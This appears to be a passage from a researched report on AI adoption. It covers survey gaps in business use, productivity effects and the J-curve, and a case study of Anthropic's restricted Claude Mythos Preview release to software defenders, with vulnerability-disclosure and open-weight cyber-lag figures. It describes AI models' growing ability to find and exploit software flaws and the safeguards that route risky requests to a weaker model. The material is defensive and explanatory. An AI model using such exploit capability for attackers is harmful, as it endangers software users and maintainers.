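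This internal use can begin before the public has access to a model. Sumner ported Bun with a version of Claude Fable 5 that Anthropic had not yet released. The researchers who estimated a fourfold gain in March were using Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff had before any customer did. So for AI research, the deployment gap may close before outsiders know a capability exists, which matters for any safety plan that relies on a delay. The companies also have a strong reason to hurry. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails.

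### How far ordinary users are behind

In a January 2026 report, OpenAI tried to measure how much more the heaviest ChatGPT users get out of it than ordinary subscribers do. It counted reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model generates while working on a problem, before it answers. Harder questions usually need more of them, so OpenAI treats the count as a sign of how deeply someone uses the model. It compared only ChatGPT Plus subscribers, so that everyone had similar access.

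| Group | Reasoning tokens per person, compared with the typical user | Reasoning tokens per message |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy user (95th percentile) | 7 times | Almost 3 times |
| Average OpenAI employee | 15 times | More than 5 times |

Dividing the first column by the second suggests that heavy users send a little over twice as many messages as typical users, and OpenAI's staff up to three times as many. Most of the difference therefore comes from what people ask rather than how often they ask.

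OpenAI calls this difference a "capability overhang", a term it uses for any gap between what AI tools can do and how typical people use them, whether or not the gap could close suddenly. In a separate statement, it argues that heavy users can produce more economically valuable work because they apply advanced features to more kinds of tasks.

But more reasoning tokens don't necessarily mean more value. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it reported that the model did better than its predecessor o3 while generating 50 to 80% fewer tokens. Someone who switched models and kept asking the same questions would have got better answers but looked like a shallower user when measured by tokens. Each extra token may also add less value than the one before. If value grew with the square root of the number of tokens, for instance, a person who used seven times as many would get only about 2.6 times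 the value.

The comparison also measures the gap between two groups of users, which is different from the gap between use and capability. Almost every service, even one that meets all its customers' needs, has some customers who use it far more than the median customer. OpenAI acknowledges that its measure is imperfect but thinks the true gap is larger, because the figures leave out its most expensive subscription and programmers who use its models through other software. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the findings, which *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026) uses to promote the company's partnerships with governments.

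The same report has simpler evidence that does not depend on counting tokens. Among people who used the company version of ChatGPT at least once a month, 19% had never used it to analyse data, 14% had never used a reasoning model and 12% had never used it to search the web, even though their employers were already paying for all three. Some of these people may have had no data to analyse, but it is less likely that 12% of office workers never needed to look anything up.

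## Generative AI in ordinary firms: how wide the gap is and what causes it

Those office workers had employers that paid for AI, but only about a quarter of American businesses were using it in autumn 2026, according to the Census Bureau. Every two weeks, the Bureau asks part of a sample of 1.2 million businesses whether they have used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 25.0% on November 1, 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a record of the answers by the consultancy Kent Applied.

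At that pace the share would pass half in about three years. Electric motors took ten years to go from a quarter of factory capacity to half, but factories had to buy and install them. A business can answer yes to the Census Bureau after fairly light use of a chatbot. Businesses have become better at predicting their own use of AI. TechInformed describes a government paper that compared their plans with what they did six months later. In 2023 they expected much faster growth than occurred. In late 2025 just over 20% expected to be using AI in six months, and six months later just over 21% were.

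Large firms are much more likely than small ones to use AI. About 41% of firms with at least 250 employees were using it by early October 2026, compared with 21 to 24% of those with fewer than 50, according to Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Use varies just as widely between industries. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that use in May was 39.7% in the information industry and around 14% in retail.

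### Why surveys give such different answers

Other surveys put AI use as high as 90%. In the table, the figures for American workers and executives come from *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), and the weighted Census figure comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026). *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) gives the figures from the payments company Ramp and the consultancy McKinsey. The British figures come from the ONS, Britain's national statistics office.

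| Measure | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American businesses using AI in any function in the past two weeks | November 2026 | 25% |
| The same, weighted by number of employees | November 2025–January 2026 | 32% |
| American workers using generative AI in their jobs | November 2025 | 41% |
| American workers using it daily | November 2025 | 12% |
| American workers whose firm uses AI, according to executives | November 2025 | 78% |
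| American businesses on Ramp that paid for an AI product that month | September 2026 | 56% |
| British businesses with at least ten employees using any AI technology | June 2026 | 35% |
| British businesses of that size using AI extensively | June 2026 | About 3.5% |
| McKinsey respondents whose organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | May–June 2026 | Nearly 90% |

Small changes in survey wording greatly affect measured AI use. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked businesses about AI "in producing goods or services". Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, points out that using AI only to automate customer service is different from needing it to make a product. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that 3.7% of businesses said yes in September 2023 and about 10% in late 2025. The figure jumped to about 18% when the Bureau broadened the question to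 any business function, so joining the two series would show a surge that did not happen.

The Bureau changed the wording again in October 2026, when an executive order required it to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The share of businesses answering yes barely changed. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that 13.9% did not know, up from 10 or 11% a year earlier, but nobody has established that the new name caused the increase.

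The Census figure also depends on how firms are weighted. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but more than half of employees work for firms with at least 250, so a survey that counts every firm equally mostly measures small firms. Around the end of 2025, weighting by employees raised the Census figure only from 18% to 32%, which leaves 46 points of the gap with the 78% from executives to other causes. Allen thinks such differences between samples explain much of the gap. Executives may also count any use anywhere in the company, and may feel some pressure to report it. Only about 10% of businesses answered the Census Bureau's detailed questions that winter, and they may differ from those that did not.

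Payments are harder to exaggerate. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) states that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September 2026, which matches Ramp's index. But the index covers only Ramp's customers, who are probably keener on new software than the average firm. It also misses free tools, and it can count companies that pay for subscriptions their staff rarely use.

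### Light use in most firms that have AI

Among British businesses that use AI, 10% told the ONS that they used it extensively. The number of businesses using AI nearly tripled between late 2023 and June 2026, but the average number of kinds of AI technology each one used rose only from 1.4 to 1.6. In the United States, Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of businesses using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Workers with access to generative AI mainly used it for writing, looking things up and analysing documents.

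Anthropic's economists compared use with ability more directly in March 2026. They started with an older estimate of which tasks a language model could make at least twice as fast, then checked which of those tasks people were doing with Claude. In computing and mathematical occupations, models could in theory help with 94% of tasks, while use of Claude covered 33%. The true gap was probably smaller, because people also use other companies' models. The older estimate is also a judgement about what should be possible, and some of those tasks may be harder for a model than they look.

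WRKdefined's *The Deployment Paradox* summarises records from more than 1,500 organisations with the company version of ChatGPT. Their use grew substantially after adoption, and the early adopters tended to be larger firms that had already invested more in intangible assets.

### Little effect on productivity or jobs so far

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm in the past three years. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI regularly themselves, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week.

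That average makes the result less surprising. Suppose everyone in a firm used AI for 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week and did twice as much in that time. The firm would gain the equivalent of another 1.5 hours per person, or less than 4%, and few executives could pick that out from everything else that affects a firm over three years. Experiments on single tasks can therefore find large gains while firms notice nothing. In the best-known study, *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that an AI assistant helped about 5,000 customer support workers, who could use it all day, resolve roughly 15% more problems an hour.

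The same executives expected that over the following three years AI would raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and cut employment by 0.7%. Their employees expected it to increase employment by 0.5%.

Surveys have found small effects on employment in both directions. In the winter of 2025–26, 2.3% of American businesses told the Census Bureau that AI had increased their total employment in the past six months, and 2.0% said it had reduced it. In Britain, among businesses using AI to improve their operations, 6% reported fewer staff and 1% reported more. These surveys could miss a slowdown in hiring, because a firm that would have hired ten people without AI but hired nobody may report no change.

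Official records avoid some of that problem. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to their pay and hours. They found no effect on either and ruled out an average effect above 1%. Their data end in 2024, before coding agents were common. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* gives one reason to expect larger effects later, since businesses that used AI in more functions and had adapted their operations to it were more likely to report job cuts.

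### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

The most quoted number about AI in business comes from *The GenAI Divide*, which researchers at MIT's Project NANDA published in July 2025. *The GenAI Divide* concluded that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI, based on a review of about 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviews with people at 52 organisations and a survey of 153 senior leaders. Newspapers turned this into a 95% failure rate for pilots, but the study's own figures give a different rate.

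| | Investigated | Ran a pilot | Put into successful use |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbots, such as ChatGPT | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| AI tools built for a particular task | 60% | 20% | 5% |

The 95% includes every organisation that never tried a task-specific tool. Of those that ran a pilot, one in four succeeded (5 ÷ 20), a failure rate of 75%, compared with 20% for general chatbots. The study counted a task-specific tool as a success only if users or executives had noticed a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. A pilot that saved each employee an hour a week could easily fail that test.

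The sample was small and not random. McKinsey's survey a year later had a less negative result, with 37% of respondents attributing some positive effect on earnings to AI. That figure is also based on respondents' opinions, and more than a third of them worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. The safest conclusion is that most companies had little to show for generative AI in 2025. *Firm Data on AI* confirms this with a much larger sample of executives.

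### The productivity J-curve

In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) suggest why a valuable technology might look disappointing at first. Statisticians record a new warehouse as an asset as well as a cost, but they mostly record only the wages when a company's staff spend a year cleaning up records, rewriting procedures and training each other. The results will be useful for years, yet in the accounts the workers seem to have produced less.

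Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 of sales a year (all the numbers here are invented). For two years, ten of them stop their normal work to prepare the firm for AI. What they build is worth as much as the sales they would otherwise have made.

| Year | Workers preparing for AI | Sales | Measured output per worker | Output per worker, counting what they built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
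| 0 | 0 | $10.0 million | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 | 10 | $9.0 million | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 | 10 | $9.0 million | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 3 | 0 | $11.2 million | $112,000 | $112,000 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% and then rises by 24% between years 2 and 3. The measure overstates the fall because it leaves out $2 million of new procedures and skills. It also overstates the rise, which is partly a return on that $2 million, because the accounts don't include the cost of that investment. If such an investment has to earn 15% a year, $300,000 of the year 3 sales goes toward that return, and the real improvement over year 0 is 9%.

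For a whole economy, let u be unmeasured investment as a share of all output, and r the share of income that goes to the unmeasured assets. Write g for a growth rate, with U for unmeasured investment, R for the stock of unmeasured assets and K for ordinary capital. Then, as long as u is small,

true productivity growth − measured growth ≈ u(g(U) − g(K)) − r(g(R) − g(K)).

Early on, firms rapidly increase their unmeasured investment but have accumulated few unmeasured assets, so the investment has the larger effect and official growth figures are too low. Later, the investment levels off while the assets keep growing, and official growth figures are too high. If everything grows at the same rate, this error in the growth figures disappears, however large the unmeasured assets are.

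Nobody can look up the value of rewritten procedures, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues inferred it from stock prices. If software raises a company's market value by much more than the software cost, the difference may be the value of what the company has built around it. They used this method to estimate that American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than official measures, because of unmeasured assets related to computer hardware and software. This is a difference in the level of productivity that built up over many years. Spread over thirty years, for example, it would add about half a percentage point to annual growth.

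Stock prices are a weak point in the estimate because investors also pay more for companies that face little competition, as many software-heavy companies do. The curve is also hard to test while it is still falling, because spending that will pay off later looks the same in the accounts as spending that never will. The executives' answers do not fit the dip very well either. They mostly reported no change in productivity, and firms whose leaders use AI for 1.5 hours a week have probably not begun much reorganising. As with the cotton mills, much of the delay may come before the serious investment.

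### A test in American factories

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the curve in individual firms. They collected data with the Census Bureau on tens of thousands of manufacturers for 2017 and 2021, then compared how performance changed at those that adopted AI and those that did not. This was before ChatGPT, so the AI was mostly industrial, such as software that inspects parts or predicts when a machine will break.

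Factories that adopted AI became less productive and less profitable in the short run. *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (Zeng, Wang and Sun, 2025) cites a loss of 2%. A summary from MIT gives 1.33 percentage points, or as much as 60 after correcting for some firms being more likely than others to choose AI. Because that correction can increase the estimate more than fortyfold, the direction of the effect is more believable than its estimated size.

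Other results fit the idea of a disruptive reorganisation. Factories with AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and employed fewer people. Older factories had more to disrupt than young ones with the same technology, and they had the largest losses. About a third of their loss came from abandoning structured management practices, such as tracking performance against targets.

The evidence for the later rise is weaker. Firms that had adopted AI before 2017 grew faster afterwards, but this finding holds only for firms that survived. If AI projects contributed to the failure of some early adopters, the finding overstates the technology's benefits.

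### What firms lack

In a June 2026 survey by the ONS, 41% of British businesses with at least ten employees reported no barrier to adopting AI. Lack of expertise was one of the most common barriers, rising to about 18% among businesses with 100 to 249 employees. Between 7% and 14% named cost, depending on the size of the business. Fewer mentioned regulation or objections from staff. Earlier ONS research found that many businesses could not identify a use for AI.

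These answers describe the obstacles a manager has already met. A firm that has only tried a chatbot has not yet discovered that its customer records contradict each other, so it may truthfully report no barriers. Interviews with companies further along are better at finding such problems but cannot show how common the problems are. Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Agentic AI in Industry*, interviewed 16 people at 12 companies about using AI to develop software. They recruited the interviewees through professional networks, which favoured companies already interested in AI.

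Of the 12 companies, seven used AI only as an assistant, four gave agents limited tasks, and one had several agents working together. In four of the 12, experiments had gone further than anything the company would put into everyday use. One company in a safety-regulated industry had built a set of agents that broke a possible malfunction into scenarios and rated how serious each was. Safety work requires documented limits on how a tool behaves, and the agents did not always give the same answer, so the company could not rely on them and a person still had to make the final assessment.

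The other main problem was information. Companies kept requirements, designs and regulations in separate places, and some used programming languages or hardware that rarely appear in training data. Confidentiality made this worse because companies that could not send their code to an outside provider had to run smaller, less capable models themselves. Agents still did well where the job was narrow and someone could check the result. One company reported that code-review agents had cut the time to fix a bug from days or weeks to hours.

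Zeng and colleagues found a similar effect across whole industries. They followed Chinese listed companies from 2016 to 2022 and used patents to measure how far each technical field had combined with AI. A company's investment in AI raised productivity more in fields that were ready for it, mostly because of progress outside the company. In drug discovery, for example, early projects struggled because biological data was scattered and hard to obtain, which a single company could do little about, however well it managed its staff.

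### When better AI makes a firm use less of it

An agent that can answer emails is safer than one that can also move money, and firms usually have to grant more access to get more value. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, shows how this could make a firm cut back when AI improves. The firm chooses how widely to deploy AI, α, and how much to spend on security, d. Its profit is

(θ + μ)α − ½α² − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d.

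Here θ is the AI's capability and μ is how ready the organisation is to use it. The second term is the rising cost of fitting AI into more of the work. The fraction α/(α + d) is the chance of a security breach, and λαθ is the damage from a breach, where λ is high if the firm has poor controls on what an agent can access. Damage increases with capability because the firm is assumed to give better systems more access.

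Choosing the best d first, and then the best α, gives

α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ),

provided λθ is at least 1. The table uses μ = 5 and invented values for the rest.

| Capability (θ) | Deployment with poor controls (λ = 4) | Deployment with good controls (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 9 | 3 | 9 |
| 16 | 6 | 14 |

With poor controls, a fourfold improvement in capability reduces deployment from 3 to 2, and deployment returns to 3 only when capability reaches 9. Every improvement increases deployment when the firm has good controls.

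Choi cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more access than they needed and only 22% applied access rules consistently. These organisations went ahead with agents despite poor controls. Security concerns may therefore slow adoption less than they should, though the figures don't establish this.

Insurance could also slow adoption. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. Berkley's proposed exclusion would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion yet. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for much of the industry, also introduced optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026.

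Insurers fear that one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once, the same accumulation problem they have with fleets of driverless cars. An insurance exclusion for AI-related losses matters little to a firm that uses AI to draft internal emails, but much more to one whose AI agent advises customers or signs contracts. There is no good evidence yet on how many firms have held back from using AI because of such exclusions.

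### Slow organisations or missing abilities?

Missing data, poor controls and untrained staff suggest that organisations cause most of the delay. Many economists accept this view, as do the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, disagrees. In essays from June and December 2025, he argued that people use slow adoption as an excuse for abilities the models lack.

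Patel argued that an AI system with a human employee's abilities should be easier to take on than a new hire. Companies constantly hire strangers, although hiring is expensive, a bad choice can be hard to undo, and new employees take several months to become useful, learning from mistakes and corrections. The AI system could read all the company's messages and documents in minutes, and once one copy had learned the job, every other copy would know it too. Companies pay knowledge workers tens of trillions of dollars a year and were paying AI companies a tiny fraction of that, so Patel concluded that the models could not yet do the work.

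Patel considers learning on the job the most important missing ability. He compares using a language model to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, then sending them away and writing better instructions for the next. Nobody would learn to play that way, however good the instructions became. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made a similar complaint on Patel's podcast in October 2025. Even *The GenAI Divide*, which people often quote to criticize badly run companies, blamed tools that do not remember feedback or adapt to the firm. Project NANDA, which produced the report, develops infrastructure for AI agents, so it had some interest in that diagnosis.

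A new employee fits in easily partly because society has spent centuries building complements for people, such as employment contracts, professional licences and rules about who pays when an employee causes harm. Amazon blocks shopping agents because they are not human customers. Even if the AI worked perfectly, Amazon would have the same commercial reason to block it, and Medicare would still refuse to pay for a scan that no doctor had read. Patel's argument is strongest for office work inside a single company, where managers can give an agent whatever access they like.

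The two sides can also read the same evidence differently. One person interviewed for *Agentic AI in Industry* said that comparing agents with developers was unfair because "the agents do not have all the information". This could point to poor record-keeping or to a limitation of the agents, since the human developers worked with the same scattered records and managed by asking colleagues and remembering the answers.

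Generative AI use differs between places with the same models, which is evidence that complements matter. The ONS cites research in which 43% of American workers used generative AI in their jobs in early 2026, compared with 36% in Britain and less in France, Germany and Italy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, puts adoption above 50% of the population in some countries and probably below 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Limits in the models' abilities cannot explain most of these differences, although models work less well in some languages. Those limits could still explain why use is shallow almost everywhere.

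Changes over time are harder to interpret. Between March 2025 and March 2026, the length of software tasks that Anthropic's best model could finish about half the time rose from less than two hours of human work to about 12 hours. The share of American businesses using AI rose much more slowly. Either ability was not the main limit on adoption, or tests of that kind do not measure the abilities that firms need. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives some support to the second explanation, warning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful a system will be in practice.

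A better test would vary the model and the organisation separately. A large company could give some teams a new model and others the old one, and tidy up the records and procedures of half the teams in each group. If tidying helps a lot whichever model a team uses, organisation is the main obstacle. If the new model does as well in untidy teams as in tidy ones, the old model's ability was the main obstacle. The experiment would have to last months, because Patel's claim is about improvement over time. It would be strong evidence for him if an agent were no better at a job in its sixth month than in its first week, while a new employee in the same team had become much better.

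Comparing new companies with established ones is a rougher test of what causes the gap than an experiment would be. Like the manufacturers who built single-storey plants in the 1920s, new companies have no old procedures to replace. If the way established firms are organised is the obstacle, companies founded around AI should need far fewer people to do the same work, and should take customers from those firms. If they end up hiring nearly as many people, the models probably cannot do the work yet.

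## Claude Mythos Preview: a model held back to give defenders time

In April 2026, Anthropic held back a working model, Claude Mythos Preview, so that other people could prepare for it, which no developer in the earlier cases had done. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders, who could search their own systems before attackers had a comparable tool. This restricted release is the most direct test so far of a safety window, and Anthropic has published enough figures to show much of what defenders did with the time.

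### The adaptation buffer

Training the world's best AI model keeps getting more expensive, but matching an older model's abilities rapidly gets cheaper. Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, notes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that a task which once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip a couple of years later. A government trying to stop everyone from gaining a particular dangerous ability would therefore have to monitor more and more computers. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

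Toner's alternative is to accept that the ability will spread and use the time before it does to prepare. She calls this time an adaptation buffer, which runs from when a capability appears in the leading models until it is available to almost anyone. Companies can delay its end by keeping their newest models private for a while, and better testing and forecasting can give earlier warning of what is coming, so preparations can start sooner.

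Toner warns that the buffer may still be too short. Operators of power grids or hospitals may be unable to overhaul their security in time, or someone may find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Her argument covers only people misusing AI, and she is much less confident that society could adapt in the same way to AI systems that escape human control.

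### What Anthropic did in April

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced the model together with Project Glasswing, its programme for giving defenders access. The eleven outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software could also use the model. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Open-source software is code that anyone may read and reuse, and much commercial software depends on it. Its maintainers are often volunteers.

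Anthropic held the model back because the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the safeguards against misuse were not yet good enough. It had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It had also found one in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. The maintainers had fixed both by the time of the announcement.

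Independent tests also found the model exceptional. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, estimates how long human experts would need for the security tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, compared with an estimate of 8 months made three months earlier. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were well above even the faster trend. A later version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks on computer networks, although nobody was defending those networks.

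By Toner's definition, the preparations could have started before April, because anyone following the results of earlier models had some warning. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, found more than 500 flaws in open-source software, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS.

### From a suspected flaw to a fix

When a model reports a flaw, someone has to reproduce it, judge how serious it is, check that nobody has already fixed it and write a report the maintainer can act on. The maintainer then has to design a fix that breaks nothing else. By convention, the finder keeps the details private for up to 90 days to allow time for this. Anthropic used six outside security firms for most of the checking.

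By late May, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The table tracks the flaws that Mythos Preview rated as serious (high or critical). Its figures are for May 22 and come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report with the same title as the announcement.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Found, and rated serious by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
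| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Serious flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

Not all of the 530 come from the 1,094 above, because Anthropic sent about 175 of them unchecked to maintainers who had asked for everything.

About 91% of the flaws people checked were real, but only 62% were both real and serious. Even so, false alarms were a minor problem compared with the shortage of people. Nobody had yet checked 72% of the flaws, and another 827 confirmed serious ones were waiting for Anthropic to report them. Maintainers had fixed 14% of those it had reported.

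Anthropic gave several reasons for the low number of fixes. Most reports were still within the 90 days, and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so the company had probably missed some fixes. But it also acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded and some had asked it to send reports more slowly. Fixing a serious flaw took two weeks on average. If that average covers only flaws already fixed, it leaves out the slowest cases.

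By November, the 90 days had passed for the spring reports. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, recorded the May totals for flaws of every severity. Anthropic (2026) gives the same totals for November 2.

| Flaws of every severity | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Found by Anthropic's models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
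| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without an outside check (included above) | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Fixed, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The outside firms had checked 6,376 flaws by November and confirmed 6,009, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of these to maintainers. Some of the others were already known, but Anthropic says it lacked the capacity to report the many that were not. Part of the delay therefore occurred at Anthropic, before any volunteer had seen a report.

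### Two counts of the fixes

Anthropic publishes its results as totals on a dashboard and as a ledger of individual flaws. In September, Patrick Garrity pointed out in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) that the two did not match. In November, Garrity updated only the ledger's count, in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The dashboard's November total in the table comes from Anthropic.

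| Flaws fixed | Early September | November 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard | 421 | 629 | +208 |
| Ledger | 202 | 217 | +15 |

The ledger showed that repairs had almost stopped, while the dashboard showed them continuing at more than 20 a week. Cornelißen (2026), in the German analysis *Glasswing*, attributes the difference to what each counts. The dashboard counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, even if they never replied to Anthropic. The ledger marks only some of these as fixed. The dashboard is probably the better measure of repair, but outsiders cannot use the ledger to confirm the 412 fixes it does not mark.

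Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells data on security flaws, so it has a commercial interest in showing that Anthropic's information is unreliable. Anthropic has an interest in showing that the programme works. Some of Garrity's criticisms are well supported. Among the flaws in the September ledger that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious, while the maintainers rated 51.3% as serious. Maintainers had also fixed 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them.

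VulnCheck's interpretation of the duplicates is weaker. The number of ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 to about 1,670 in two months, and Garrity took this as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws while Anthropic withheld them. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that the company itself had listed twice. The rise shows poor record-keeping, which wasted the time of maintainers who received the same report more than once, but it does not show that anyone else had found the flaws.

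### Why companies fixed their own code faster

Both counts exclude what Glasswing's partners fixed in their own software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. A Palo Alto Networks release included over five times as many fixes as usual. Together, about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month or so, but they have not published how many they fixed.

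Anthropic also sells Claude Security, a tool that lets companies scan their own code with a publicly available model. Its customers fixed more than 2,100 flaws in the first three weeks, or about 700 a week. Maintainers fixed about 23 a week of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported between May and November. The first rate is about thirty times the second, though the two figures cover different numbers of organisations and perhaps very different flaws.

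Anthropic attributes much of the difference in repair speed to who owns the code. A company that scans its own code has paid staff who know how the software works. They can test a suspected flaw, fix it and release the new version without contacting anyone outside the company. A report of a flaw in open-source software has to go from Anthropic to a security firm, then to a maintainer who may have another job and did not ask for the scan. Firefox is also open source, but Mozilla employs people to maintain it, so publishing the code is not what slows repairs.

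The reports can create a lot of work for maintainers such as Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl. In May, hours of work on five supposedly confirmed flaws verified only one, which was of low severity. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Stenberg later received 45 more. Of the first 34 he assessed, 19 were not security flaws, six were real but minor, and nine were still undecided. Curl has been examined unusually thoroughly, so other projects may get more useful reports.

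In October Anthropic launched a scanner that maintainers can request for their own projects. By then the company had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who wanted them in bulk. This gets around Anthropic's shortage of checkers by leaving the checking to maintainers, who were already short of time.

Other projects check more of their findings before reporting them, and report fewer. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Cornelißen runs a small scanning service that checks every flaw before reporting it, and says maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it has reported. That rate is much higher than Anthropic's 12%, but it is self-reported and covers very few flaws.

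Human checking and repair had become the missing complement, much as Anthropic's engineers had found they could not read code as fast as Claude wrote it. Most of April's funding was $100 million in credits for using the model, which can find flaws and draft fixes. Only the $4 million in donations could pay for people to do this work. In June, Anthropic promised in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) to shift its support steadily from finding flaws to reporting and fixing them. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports another $35 million for open-source security in August, again as credits.

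### When the window closed

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* explains that Fable 5 shares an underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, a less restricted version that Anthropic gave to the existing Glasswing partners. When someone asks Fable 5 for risky help in areas such as hacking or biology, the system passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. OpenAI also reserves unrestricted versions of its models for vetted users.

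Only a week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other company had developed sufficiently robust safeguards. It may have wanted safeguards that were precise as well as strong, but released Fable 5 with strong, imprecise ones. Anthropic said at the launch that these safeguards would also block some legitimate security work. In October it expanded a scheme that gives verified security professionals three levels of access with fewer blocks.

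If the safeguards worked, the release ended the defenders' exclusive use of the model without giving attackers the same help. Safeguards protect much less once there is an equally capable open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. Users can often remove that model's safeguards, and its developer cannot recall it. The date when open-weight models catch up is therefore a better marker for the end of Toner's buffer than the release date.

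AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put the open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, roughly matched the leading models from February on a set of 70 short tasks, and one from the previous November on a longer simulated attack. AISI considers the longer tests weaker evidence because it had fewer of them.

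A joint British and American test that month showed how far ahead Mythos-level models still were. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, while the best American models averaged 28.5.

In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, gave a slightly longer estimate based on GLM-5.3. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that an open-weight model had reached this level for the first time, on three new simulated networks with stronger security.

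| Estimate | Open-weight models tested | Lag on security tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Released January–September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months, from the release dates |

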